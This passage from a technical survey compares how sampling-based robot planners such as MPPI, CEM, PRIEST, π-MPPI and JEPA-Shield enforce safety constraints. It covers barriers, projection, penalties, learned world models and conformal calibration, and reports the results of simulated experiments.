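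They tested the two filters on a simulated vehicle that had to pass between two obstacles, varying the gap's width and the sharpness s. The table shows the 4,400 runs with the smoothed barrier, grouped by s times the true barrier value at the gap. According to the theory, the gap is closed when this product is below ln 2, about 0.69.

| Sharpness × barrier value | Runs | Passed through the gap | Got stuck |
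|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | 1,050 | 0% | 99.6% |
| 0.69 to 1 | 350 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 or more | 3,000 | 100% | 0% |

The failures just above the threshold occurred because the gap, though open, was so narrow that none of the 50 sampled rollouts went through it. Exact-Safe MPPI could pass through gaps that smoothing had closed. But in the narrowest gap between round obstacles, it got through in only 60 per cent of runs and never reached the goal, so Coker and Cui left that case out of the comparison. Neither filter broke a safety rule in any of the 4,950 runs.

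Very high sharpness isn't a safe way to avoid the problem. On an approximate reconstruction of Rabiee and Hoagg's map with nine constraints, the smoothed filter had no violations at a sharpness of 5, 20 or 50. It had 34 at 200 and 53 at 1,000, in 400 runs each, because the formula becomes hard to evaluate accurately where barriers are nearly equal. Exact-Safe MPPI had no violations. A version that enforced only the nearest barrier did have violations, and its actions switched rapidly back and forth.

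These results favour the exact filter over the smoothed one in narrow gaps, but Coker and Cui didn't compare either filter with MPPI using a penalty. A hinge penalty is zero in a gap that the robot can pass through without contact, so it would also leave the gap open, but it wouldn't guarantee safety.

### When the motors are too weak

Parwana and colleagues compared BR-MPPI with Shield-MPPI, SC-MPPI, GS-MPPI and a version of MPPI that filters only the executed action. They ran 100 trials of each method on five simulated robots with limited actions. An automatic tuner chose each method's settings separately for each robot. The comparison didn't include MPPI with only a penalty.

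BR-MPPI succeeded in 87 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the robot, and never collided. Its remaining trials ended in a timeout or with the robot stuck. Each of the other four methods had unsafe trials on at least one robot. Parwana and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the other methods' theorems, because the robots didn't meet the theorems' assumptions. A barrier based on distance may require more braking than the motors can deliver. GS-MPPI's formula can also produce a correction beyond the motors' limits, and the guarantee can fail when the robot applies only part of that correction. SC-MPPI's feedback works only near its reference plan.

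BR-MPPI was the safest method in this test even though it has no proof of safety. But the tuner selected settings mainly by how often the robot reached its goal, which may have favoured aggressive ones for the other methods. BR-MPPI also took 26 to 145 milliseconds to compute each command, longer than GS-MPPI or the version with a filter on the executed action.

All of these methods also need an accurate h. Parwana and colleagues replaced BR-MPPI's exact distance calculation with a neural network trained on the robot's shape, which cut the computing time by more than half. Two of the three robots they tested still had no collisions, but the third, a simple wheeled robot, went from no collisions to 11 in 100 trials.

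## Projecting samples onto the allowed set

The filters described so far correct actions one at a time during a rollout. A planner can also repair a whole sampled sequence before scoring it, by replacing it with the nearest allowed sequence. The repaired samples are safe, but MPPI averages them, and whether the average is also safe depends on the shape of the allowed set.

### Limits on actions

The simplest way to keep actions within limits is to clip each sampled action before the world model uses it. *MPPI-VS* (2021), which steers a robot using camera images, does this instead of penalizing excessive actions in the cost, because a penalty would make the motor's limits soft constraints. The clipped action is passed only to the world model, so the samples themselves stay Gaussian and MPPI's formulas still hold. The averaged plan may then contain excessive actions, so the robot also has to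 clip the action it executes.

The alternative is to sample from a truncated distribution, which never produces a forbidden action. Lei and colleagues define a truncated Gaussian with zero density outside the limits and the density inside them scaled up so that the total probability is still one.

Clipping and truncation can shift the average sample by different amounts. Suppose the robot in the hall plans to drive at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the draws exceed the limit. Clipping moves them to exactly 2, so the batch averages 1.8 metres per second. Truncation replaces them with slower draws, so the batch averages 1.6. If every sample has the same cost and the planner averages the corrected actions, truncation slows the robot down twice as much as clipping does.

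Smoothing can undo either correction, since a filter applied after the average may push an action back over the limit. Tracy and colleagues avoid this by building each action sequence as a B-spline, a smooth curve shaped by a few control points. The curve stays inside the convex hull of its control points, so keeping those points within the limits also keeps every action within them.

### When an average of safe samples is safe

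A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Any weighted average of its members is then also in the set, provided the weights are non-negative and add up to one, as MPPI's do. Action limits define a convex set, so if every sample respects them, the average does too, regardless of the costs, temperature or batch size.

This argument fails for most obstacles. The safe positions to the left of the pillar form a convex set, as do those to the right, but their union isn't convex, so an average of safe samples can hit the pillar. If samples pass 60 centimetres from its centre on both sides, their weighted average clears it only if the samples on one side have at least eleven-twelfths of the total weight.

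Choosing a side in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two samples both go around the left side, but one is slower. When the slow one is 60 centimetres in front of the pillar's centre, the fast one may already be 60 centimetres behind it. MPPI averages the two positions at the same time step, which puts the robot in the middle of the pillar.

Even when the wall is flat, the average of two safe actions can be unsafe if the state doesn't depend linearly on the action. Suppose a robot chooses a direction and moves one metre, and a wall stands 60 centimetres ahead. Turning 60 degrees left or right takes the robot only 50 centimetres forward, so both actions are safe. The average of the two directions is straight ahead, which takes the robot into the wall.

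The first action is often an exception because all samples start from the same measured state. A speed limit that depends on the distance to the pillar therefore defines the same convex set of first actions for all of them. By the second step, the samples are in different places, and each one's action has been limited according to its own position. *Projection-Retraction MPPI* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore rolls out the averaged plan and corrects its actions again at the states it visits.

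### Finding the nearest allowed trajectory

Projection generalises clipping to constraints that involve several steps or variables. For each sample z, the planner solves

minimise ½‖z̄ − z‖² over all allowed z̄.

If the allowed set is closed and convex, each sample has exactly one nearest point in it. A pillar makes the set non-convex. A path through the pillar's exact centre then has two nearest allowed paths, and a numerical method may return a path that is allowed but not the nearest.

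Projection keeps samples that a large penalty would effectively discard, but it concentrates them on the boundary. If the samples' sideways positions are centred on the pillar with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, 68 per cent of them hit it. Projecting those samples sideways puts 34 per cent of the batch exactly on the left edge and 34 per cent on the right. Every sample is then safe, but their average still goes through the middle of the pillar. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey of MPPI and related planners, adds that projection distorts the sampling density, which can bias MPPI's weights and move the solution away from the true constrained optimum.

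Projection is most useful for rules that random samples almost never satisfy. When two robot arms hold one rigid object, their hands must keep the same position relative to each other, and almost every random pair of movements breaks this rule. Lee and colleagues project each sampled joint velocity onto the movements that preserve the grip, and enforce joint limits and obstacle clearances within that smaller set. A straight step along a curved set leaves a small error, so they move the final command back onto the set before sending it. In simulation, the commands for two seven-joint arms kept the hands' relative position fixed to numerical precision. The obstacle clearances hold less exactly. Their error per step is proportional to the square of the step's duration, and a safety margin has to cover it.

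### PRIEST

Rastgar, Masnavi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIEST*, apply projection to obstacles. Their planner samples paths instead of actions, describing each path by the coefficients of a polynomial in time. It works as follows:

1. Draw 110 paths from a Gaussian distribution over the coefficients.
2. Project each path toward the nearest one that avoids the obstacles and respects the limits on speed and acceleration.
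3. Measure how much violation remains in each path, and keep the 80 paths with the least.
4. Add the remaining violation to the task cost, and keep the 20 paths with the lowest total.
5. Refit the Gaussian to those 20, giving more weight to the better ones, and repeat.
6. After 13 rounds, return the best single path.

Step 2 alternates between two easy problems. First, for each moment when the path enters an obstacle, the planner finds the direction from the obstacle's centre to the path and marks the point on the obstacle's surface in that direction. It then looks for a smooth path that stays close to the original sample and passes near all the marked points. This second problem uses the same matrix for every sample, so a graphics processor can handle the whole batch at once.

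This requires ellipsoidal obstacles and a machine whose actions can be computed from its path and the path's derivatives, as is the case for quadrotors and many wheeled robots. The task cost can still be any function, including one with jumps.

The planner usually has to stop the projection before it converges, so steps 3 and 4 account for the remaining violation. Step 4 is a guardrail penalty with a weight of 1, so the planner can still choose a path that clips an obstacle if its task cost is low enough. PRIEST therefore doesn't guarantee a safe path. It does avoid averaging across an obstacle, because it returns one of its projected samples.

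Rastgar and colleagues tested PRIEST on BARN, a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses designed to trap robots. TEB and DWA are standard planners from the Robot Operating System, and log-MPPI is a variant of MPPI with different sampling noise.

| Planner | Reached the goal without collision | Average travel time | Average computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIEST | 90% | 34 s | 71 ms |
| TEB | 83% | 52 s | 39 ms |
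| DWA | 76% | 52 s | 37 ms |
| MPPI | 58% | 37 s | 19 ms |
| log-MPPI | 55% | 36 s | 19 ms |

PRIEST took almost four times as long as MPPI to compute a plan. Its higher success rate can't be attributed to projection alone, because PRIEST also samples smooth paths, which Rastgar and colleagues say lets it explore farther ahead.

Rastgar and colleagues also compared PRIEST with CEM, which used penalties, at planning a single path through randomly placed obstacles. PRIEST succeeded in 95 per cent of two-dimensional trials and 90 per cent of three-dimensional ones, compared with 78 and 74 per cent for CEM. CEM took about half as long. They attribute CEM's failures to batches in which most samples collided, and to its sensitivity to the weights in its cost function.

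Using CEM's answer as the starting point for ROCKIT, a gradient-based solver, worked about as well as PRIEST. This combination succeeded in 94 per cent of trials in two dimensions and 100 per cent in three, where it did better than PRIEST. But it took one to two seconds per path, compared with about a twentieth of a second for PRIEST.

### π-MPPI

MPPI's plans tend to be jerky, which can make a fixed-wing aircraft oscillate. *π-MPPI* (Andrejev, Manoharan and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the aircraft's speed, roll and pitch commands, as well as their first and second derivatives. All these limits are linear in the control sequence, so the allowed set is convex and the projection is a quadratic program.

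Suppose the hall robot is driving at 1 metre per second and may change its speed by at most 0.2 per step. If a sample's next two speeds are 1.6 and 1.0, the nearest allowed sequence is 1.2 and 1.0.

The planner projects each of 1,000 sampled sequences and recalculates the batch's mean and covariance, because projection changes both. It then rolls out the sequences, scores and averages them, and projects the average. By the convexity argument, this last projection would change nothing if the earlier ones were exact. It matters because the solver stops after a fixed number of iterations and can leave small violations.

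Obstacles remain in the cost as linear penalties, so projection guarantees at most that the commands are smooth. Andrejev and colleagues simulated an aircraft circling a target among 100 obstacles and another flying 5 to 15 metres above rough terrain, with 250 runs each. They gave the other planners 4,000 samples and tuned their temperatures.

| Planner | Obstacles: runs without collision | Obstacles: distance to target | Terrain: runs without collision | Terrain: distance to target |
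|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed MPPI | 90.4% | 88 m | 92.0% | 235 m |
| Smoothed MPPI, more noise | 93.6% | 81 m | 97.2% | 248 m |
| Smoothed MPPI, penalties for jerky commands | 78.4% | 92 m | 96.8% | 264 m |
| MPPI with polynomial controls | 94.0% | 81 m | 91.6% | 161 m |
| π-MPPI | 99.6% | 104 m | 99.2% | 305 m |

The method in the third row uses hinge penalties for the limits that π-MPPI enforces by projection. These penalties reduced the violations but made collisions among the obstacles more common. Andrejev and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalties are hard to balance against the other costs. π-MPPI also uses polynomial controls, but the fourth row shows that these alone don't explain its low collision rate.

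*π-MPPI* says in its introduction that the method also gets closer to the target, but in both tests it stayed the farthest from the target. Some of its safety may therefore come from flying wider circles.

π-MPPI ran at about 50 plans a second on a laptop's graphics card. A neural network that guesses the solver's starting point brought the computing time close to that of ordinary MPPI, but it didn't always help. With two solver iterations, it raised the share of collision-free runs over terrain from 82 to 91 per cent. With five iterations, the solver did better without it, at 99 per cent against 90.

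### Reshaping the sampling distribution

A planner can also repair the distribution instead of each sample. In *CoRL-MPPI* (Dergachev, Pshenitsyn and colleagues, 2025), many robots cross paths without a central controller. Each robot uses the position and velocity of each neighbour to derive a linear limit on its own actions. Before sampling, it solves a small convex problem to find the smallest change to the mean and spread of its Gaussian that makes a sample satisfy the limits with a chosen probability.

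For a single limit u ≤ b and a probability of 95 per cent, the condition is

mean + 1.64 · standard deviation ≤ b.

Suppose the hall robot may approach the pillar at no more than 1 metre per second, and the planner samples speeds with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the samples exceed the limit. To reduce that share to 5%, the mean has to fall to 0.18 if the standard deviation stays the same, but only to 0.67 if the standard deviation shrinks to 0.2.

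This calculation requires Gaussian noise, limits that are linear in the action, and a world model whose next state depends linearly on the action. Dergachev and colleagues apply it to the first 3 of 30 steps. At the second and third steps, they calculate the limits for the state that the mean action leads to, although individual samples may already be in other states.

The probability of collision at each step also adds up over a journey. If each step carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of collision, a robot would have a 26 per cent chance of colliding within 300 steps, or 30 seconds.

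In simulations with up to 96 robots, CoRL-MPPI had no collisions when the robots could turn on the spot. With car-like robots, 3 per cent of runs in one of the three scenes ended in a collision. MPPI-ORCA, an earlier method that reshapes only the first action, had collisions in 40 per cent of car-like runs in the scene with several rings of robots, where CoRL-MPPI had none. The extra reshaped steps may not be the main reason for the difference, because CoRL-MPPI also draws half its samples around the actions of a trained policy and has a cost term that makes robots pass on a consistent side. Used alone, that policy led to collisions in 28 to 92 per cent of runs with robots that can turn on the spot. The full planner ran more than 10 times a second in a test with ten simulated robots.

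### Choosing the weights by constrained optimisation

Tracy and colleagues' trajectory bundle method leaves the samples alone and changes how the planner combines them. For a given batch, MPPI's weights are the ones that minimise Σ wᵢSᵢ + λ·Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ. The bundle method drops the logarithmic term and adds the constraints:

1. At each time step, take samples of the state and action close to the current plan, and evaluate the world model, the cost terms and the constraints at each one.
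2. Choose weights for each step that minimise the interpolated cost, while keeping the interpolated constraints satisfied and making each step lead to the next.
3. Sample again around the new plan, and repeat until the real violations are negligible.

Step 2 is a convex problem, with a linear penalty on any violation that remains.

The bundle method can use samples that break a rule. In the earlier problem of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, with samples at 0.5 and 1.5, MPPI with a large penalty discards the second sample and returns 0.5. The bundle method weights the samples equally and returns 1, the exact solution, as long as its penalty weight ρ is above the multiplier of 2.

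The samples must stay close enough together for the cost, constraints and world model to be nearly linear between them, or the interpolation will be inaccurate. For example, if two samples on opposite sides of the pillar each have 10 centimetres of clearance, the interpolated clearance at the pillar's centre is also 10 centimetres, but the true value is −50. The method needs no derivatives, but it improves a plan only locally, and Tracy and colleagues leave a guarantee of convergence for future work.

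In their tests, the method steered around three obstacles in fewer than 40 iterations. With a neural network as the world model, it swung up a pole on a cart in fewer than 100 iterations, while a standard gradient-based solver failed after 10,000. For a model race car, it took 130 iterations with ρ = 10,000,000 to find a lap time within 5 milliseconds of a gradient-based solver's. Each iteration solves a convex problem covering the whole trajectory, which was 254 time steps for the race car. This takes much more computation than exponential weights.

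A faster version samples only actions, as MPPI does, but it can't impose constraints on states. In a test with nine obstacles on the track, it rejected the samples that collided.

*Sampling at Scale* (Jung, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) combines penalties with constrained optimisation to plan for teams of robots. Each robot uses MPPI to find a path that its motors can follow, with quadratic penalties for collisions. A separate quadratic program adjusts copies of the paths to satisfy linearised safety constraints, ignoring the robots' dynamics. Repeated updates then reduce the differences between the paths and their copies. With 1,024 simulated drones, at least 99.7 per cent reached their goals safely, but planning took about 45 seconds. In a test with six robots crossing a field of obstacles, no runs succeeded when the penalties were removed, even though the quadratic program still enforced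 the constraints on the copies. MPPI then had no direct information about the obstacles and kept producing paths that the copies could not match.

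## Penalties computed by a learned world model

In most of the experiments so far, the programmer knew where the obstacles were and could calculate the clearance h. A robot that plans from camera images does not have h. An encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. None of these numbers is the distance to the pillar, so the designer trains a third network, a violation detector, to estimate v from a predicted latent state. The guardrail penalty is ρ times this estimate.

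An unsafe plan can now go unpenalised in two ways. In a prediction error, the world model places the robot beside the pillar when the plan would drive it into the pillar, and the detector correctly rates the predicted state as safe. In a detection error, the world model predicts the collision but the detector fails to recognise it. Either way v = 0, so the penalty is zero for every ρ. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from evaluation to distinguish wrong futures from unsafe choices. Test results often combine the two errors. For example, when a learned model replaced the exact state in TierCEM's block-pushing test, disk violations rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and either error could have contributed.

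### How search selects for errors

Suppose a planner draws 1,200 samples, of which 1,000 take an unsafe shortcut through the pillar and 200 go around it. The detector misses 1 per cent of the shortcuts. These 10 appear both safe and fast, so they rank above every safe sample. If CEM keeps 24 elites, the 10 missed shortcuts make up 42 per cent of them.

No penalty weight removes the missed shortcuts. A large ρ ranks the 990 detected shortcuts lower, and safe samples fill the 14 elite places that the missed shortcuts don't take. If the safe samples pass 60 centimetres to the left of the pillar's centre and the missed shortcuts go through the centre on average, the refitted mean passes 35 centimetres from the centre and hits the pillar. Executing the best single sample avoids averaging across an obstacle, but it is worse here because that sample is a missed shortcut.

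Drawing more samples also makes this worse. With 3,000 samples in the same proportions, the detector misses 25 shortcuts, enough to fill all 24 places. In MPPI, if each shortcut saves 2 units of task cost and the temperature λ is 1, the 10 missed shortcuts in the original batch get 27 per cent of the weight. At λ = 0.1 they get nearly all of it, although a low temperature strengthens the guardrail against violations the detector catches. The arithmetic is the same if the detector is perfect but the world model wrongly predicts, for 1 per cent of the shortcuts, that the robot slips past the pillar.

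Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimisers select actions for which a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. The problem is worse when the model learns only from a fixed set of recordings, because the robot never tries those actions and the model's errors go uncorrected.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised until a network misjudges it. To test whether planners produce such inputs by accident, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) executes the plan from every iteration of the search instead of only the last. In 7 of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. These seven combinations include both CEM and MPPI, and three released world models. With the standard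 planner, further planning increased the model's confidence but made the plan worse. These were task failures, not safety violations, but a guardrail penalty is part of the same total cost and depends on the same predictions.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* proposes checking each plan against the model's own prediction, which requires no retraining. In one comparison, the planner with this check scored 0.76, against 0.82 for a model fine-tuned on corrected labels. *Back on Track* (2026) narrows the search instead. Its CEM planner samples actions near the one an existing policy would take, because implausible actions take the world model outside its training data. This reduces exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it, and the samples must still vary enough to include a better action than the policy's.

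### Worst-case scoring over an ensemble

Robust CEM, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses prediction errors by asking several world models. The robot starts without knowing its dynamics or its constraints, and receives only a signal of 1 whenever it breaks a rule. The method works as follows:

1. Train four or five networks to predict the next state, each on 80 per cent of the robot's experience, and train one classifier to recognise violations.
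2. Roll out each of 500 action sequences through every network, and average the rewards.
3. Count a step as a violation if the classifier flags the state that any of the networks predicts.
4. Refit to the best 12 feasible sequences, or to all the feasible ones if there are fewer. If there are none, refit to the 12 with the lowest violation cost.

If four networks each wrongly predicted a safe passage for 10 per cent of the shortcuts, and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong about only 1 shortcut in 10,000. In practice, networks trained on overlapping data share many of their errors. The ensemble also does little to reduce detection errors, because a single classifier checks all four networks' predictions and can miss the same collision in each.

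The table shows the average number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, over three runs.

| Task | Robust CEM | CEM with a penalty | Random sampling with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The penalised planners used the same networks and classifier, so the gap probably comes more from how elites are chosen than from the ensemble. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation. Near a hazard, fewer than 12 samples may be safe, and penalised CEM then fills the remaining elite places with unsafe ones.

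### Costs inflated by uncertainty

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a margin that grows where the world model is unsure. Their method, CAP, replaces the predicted violation cost c of each step with

c + κ·u,

where u measures the model's uncertainty about that state and action, and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The planner, a constrained form of CEM, then looks for plans whose total inflated cost stays within a budget.

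The theory behind CAP shows that if u is at least as large as a suitable measure of the model's error for every state and action, then with a large enough κ the inflated cost is never below the true cost. This bound holds for whichever plan the search picks, even the one whose cost the model underestimates most. For worlds with finitely many states, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u that meets the condition on u with a chosen probability, based on how often the robot has tried each action in each state.

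The formula is extremely cautious. In a world of 64 squares with four moves each, and at 95 per cent confidence, it gives u = 8.9/√n after n tries. The error it bounds can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the robot has tried every move on every square about 80 times. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained problem may then have no solution, and use κ/√n instead. After each episode, they adjust κ by the difference between the measured cost and the budget, much like a Lagrange multiplier update.

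In 100 random worlds of that size, the adaptive version never broke its constraint during training, while versions with a fixed κ did and also earned less reward. The experiment adjusted κ by feedback instead of computing it from the formula, so it supports the feedback rule more than the theorem. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, an average of 1.7 out of 100 training episodes broke the limit.

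A racing car that planned from images did much worse, breaking its rule against skidding in about 93 of 200 episodes. Because the budget was zero, κ could never fall, and it rose only after a skid. Unlike an ensemble alone, the feedback responds to real violations whatever their cause. But if the cause is a detection error in a region where the predictions agree, u is small and a larger κ hardly helps.

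Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) object in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that constrained CEM treats its cost estimates as exact. Their agent also has a separately trained safe policy. It follows the plan only if learned value functions rate the plan's first action at least as good as the policy's on both reward and safety. This avoids relying on a long rollout, though the value functions can also be wrong.

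### A collision penalty read from the latent state

A detector can only use information that the encoder preserves. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on videos of two balls. LeWorldModel is a published world model with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict latent states instead of pixels. The planner controls one ball and must bring it to a target without hitting the other, which moves by itself.

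The latent states tracked the moving ball but not the controlled one. The distance between two latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in the moving ball's position and about zero with the change in the controlled ball's. A detector could not reliably have found collisions from these states. Zhu and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary head during training, a small network that recovers the objects' positions and sizes from the latent state. With a planning horizon of four steps, this raised task success from 1.1 to 92.4 per cent.

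The same kind of head can supply a guardrail penalty during planning. For this test it estimated the balls' positions directly, and CEM added to the task cost

ρ·Σ max(0, 2r − d)²,

where r is the radius of a ball, d is the predicted distance between the centres of the controlled ball and another ball, and the sum runs over all other balls and all steps. The planner never saw the true positions. The table gives results for models trained on 50,000 episodes.

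| Other balls | Collision-free, no penalty | Collision-free, with penalty | Final distance, no penalty | Final distance, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 99.0% | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 92.9% | 5.07 | 5.35 |
| 5 | 79.8% | 90.6% | 4.87 | 5.50 |

The penalty removed between half and three-quarters of the collisions. Plans ended slightly farther from the target, but overall success rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. This is direct evidence that a learned penalty can work inside CEM.

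With the penalty, about one run in ten with five other balls still had a collision. Some of these collisions may have come from prediction or detection errors. Others may have been shallow collisions that the planner predicted and accepted, since a quadratic penalty can permit small violations at any finite weight. Zhu and colleagues don't report the weight they used. Training on 50,000 episodes instead of 20,000 raised the share of collision-free runs with five balls only from 88.3 to 90.6 per cent. Telling the causes apart would require recording whether the planner had predicted each collision.

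### Violations that the model predicted

Younger did record this, for a simulated point robot that has to reach a series of goals among hazards. The world model and the detector learned from a fixed set of recorded runs. The detector estimates the distance to the nearest violation. The planner subtracts a safety margin from this estimate and treats the result as a control barrier function, whose value may shrink by at most 5 per cent per step.

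The main planner uses successive convexification, which repeatedly solves a convex approximation of the problem around the current plan. It imposes the barrier condition as a constraint at every step, with linear penalties on any remaining violation. Its starting plan comes from a small MPPI planner. The comparison planners are versions of MPPI and CEM that rank violating samples below safe ones. They use the same networks and draw 128 times as many samples as the small MPPI planner, to match the main planner's computing time.

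In the main comparison, 21 per cent of the convex planner's episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25 per cent for each sampling planner. This difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Younger pooled all six world models trained for that horizon. Imposing the rule as a constraint inside the solver therefore made little or no difference to safety when the planners shared a world model and a detector. Without the sampled starting plan, the convex planner failed in 58 per cent of episodes.

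Between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations followed a plan that already broke the barrier condition in the model, so undetected errors like those in the 1,200-sample example were a small part of the problem. More often, the planner found no plan that met the condition and, having no fallback, executed one that broke it. Some warnings may also have come too late to be useful, because a robot about to touch a hazard has no acceptable plan left.

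The same difficulty arises with the safety margin. With few hazards, raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 metres cut the violation rate from 57 to 7 per cent. With more hazards, the rate fell from 37 to 13 per cent at a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43 per cent at 0.5. A larger margin compensates for errors but leaves fewer acceptable plans. At 0.5 metres, the solver converged to a plan that still broke the condition on 26 per cent of steps. If the penalty weights exceed the multipliers, converging to such a plan indicates that no acceptable plan lies nearby, and the robot could use this as a signal to stop. When a sampling planner finds no acceptable plan, however, such plans may still exist but be rare.

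### Conformal calibration

A margin of 0.2 metres is a guess about how wrong the model can be. Conformal calibration instead computes the margin from the model's past errors.

Suppose a designer has 19 recorded drives that were not used in training. For each drive, the designer measures the largest distance between the predicted and real positions at any step. The largest of these 19 errors is 12 centimetres. If the next drive comes from the same process, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the probability that it exceeds all 19 earlier errors is at most 1 in 20. The robot will therefore stay within 12 centimetres of its predicted path with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A planner can allow for this error by treating the pillar's radius as 62 centimetres instead of 50.

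With n recorded errors and an accepted failure probability α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 1,000 recorded errors and α = 0.05, the margin is the 951st smallest. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or how the network works, but a failure probability of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 recorded errors.

A designer can calibrate a violation detector in the same way. The designer collects images of real violations, records how safe the detector rates each one, and sets the threshold high enough that at most 1 per cent of new violations would pass as safe.

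The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. Drives that a person recorded on different days in the same hall may be nearly exchangeable, but plans that an optimiser picks for their low predicted cost are not, because this selection favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. The detector in the 1,200-sample example misses 1 per cent of violations, which is consistent with perfect calibration, yet the missed violations still fill 10 of the 24 elite places.

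One repair is to require the margin to hold for all 1,200 samples at once. Keeping the total failure probability at 5 per cent then allows each sample a failure probability of only 0.05/1,200, which requires at least 23,999 recordings and usually a much wider margin. The recorded actions must also resemble the planner's samples, but CEM changes its samples at every refit. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee with the same limit. It proves a bound on the world model's error for the planner's first candidates, but notes that the bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its distribution.

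Calibrating on the plans that the planner finally selects is a better match. Each recording is then a complete trial in which the planner searches, the robot executes the chosen plan, and the designer notes the error. The next selected plan is exchangeable with the recorded ones if the situations are alike. But changing the margin changes which plans the planner selects, so the designer would then have to collect new trials.

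### Calibrated tubes around a plan

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, build calibrated errors into a planner that uses hard constraints and gradients instead of sampled penalties. They use held-out recordings to calculate how far the next latent state may lie from its prediction. Their method, SLS², then plans a path together with feedback corrections and computes a tube around it that contains every state the errors could lead to. The whole tube, not only the predicted path, must satisfy the rules and stay in the region of latent states that the recordings cover.

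For example, the method allows each step a 0.5 per cent failure probability to keep the total at 5 per cent over a ten-step plan. The guarantee that the real states stay inside the tube assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by recording runs with many random starts and goals, but the planner still determines where the model is tested. They calibrate the violation detector separately, and the tube theorem doesn't account for violations the detector misses.

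They compared the method with others on three simulated tasks, each with 35 random starts and goals. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation.

| Method | Arm with a joint limit | Gripper kept below 9 cm | Rope moved around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same constraints without tubes | 100% | 25–31% | 69–78% |
| Separate learned safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
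| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The planners in the second row imposed the rule as a hard constraint in the learned model, and up to three-quarters of their runs still broke it in the simulator. Replacing the constraint with an exact penalty would at best have produced the same plans. The tubes reduced the violations and added little computing time. SLS² took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step in total.

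### Shielding every sample

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, apply calibrated tubes to a sampling planner that parks vehicles using images from above. They keep LeWorldModel unchanged and train two networks to read its outputs. One predicts how the vehicle will move, and the other marks the unsafe areas in the current image. Each planning cycle works as follows:

1. Sample several hundred action sequences and predict the vehicle's motion for each.
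2. Surround each predicted path with a tube. Its width comes from 1,000 held-out trajectories, with α = 0.05.
3. Go through each sequence step by step, and keep its actions for as long as the vehicle could still brake to a stop with the whole tube clear of the unsafe areas. Replace the rest with braking.
4. Average the corrected sequences with MPPI's exponential weights, and repeat for six or seven rounds.
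5. Apply the same check to the final average, execute the first 0.2 seconds, and plan again.

The planner averages only samples that have passed the check, so it needs no penalty to discount unsafe ones. The last check catches an average that is itself unsafe.

Kim and colleagues tested the planner on 96 parking problems in each of three settings. The table gives the percentage of runs that parked successfully without a violation.

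| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Without calibrated tubes | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Penalty on predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

JEPA-Shield had no violations in 288 runs, so all its failures were vehicles not parking in the right place. Without the shield, 34.4 per cent of the tractor-trailer runs were unsafe. Checking only the predicted path, without the tube, allowed some violations in the two settings with simpler graphics. The tubes matter especially for the trailer, because a small error in the hitch angle moves the trailer a long way.

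The penalised planner in the last row was unsafe in 36.5, 41.7 and 12.5 per cent of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the rollouts and the detector, and to the fact that a finite penalty cannot certify safety. However, the penalised planner also parked far less often than the planner without a shield, so the two differed in more than the guardrail. The penalised planner estimated a single clearance value from the latent states, whereas the other planners predicted the vehicle's motion and compared it with a map. No planner in the comparison applied a penalty to the calibrated tube, so the results do not show how much the hard check itself adds.

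The guarantee covers only plans executed to the end without replanning. Such a plan satisfies the constraints at the end of each 0.2-second block with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In the tests, however, the planner replanned after every block. One successful parking manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or 127 blocks. If each new plan had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving its tube, all 127 would stay inside in only about one in 650 manoeuvres. No run failed, possibly because the vehicle executes only the start of each plan, where errors are smallest.

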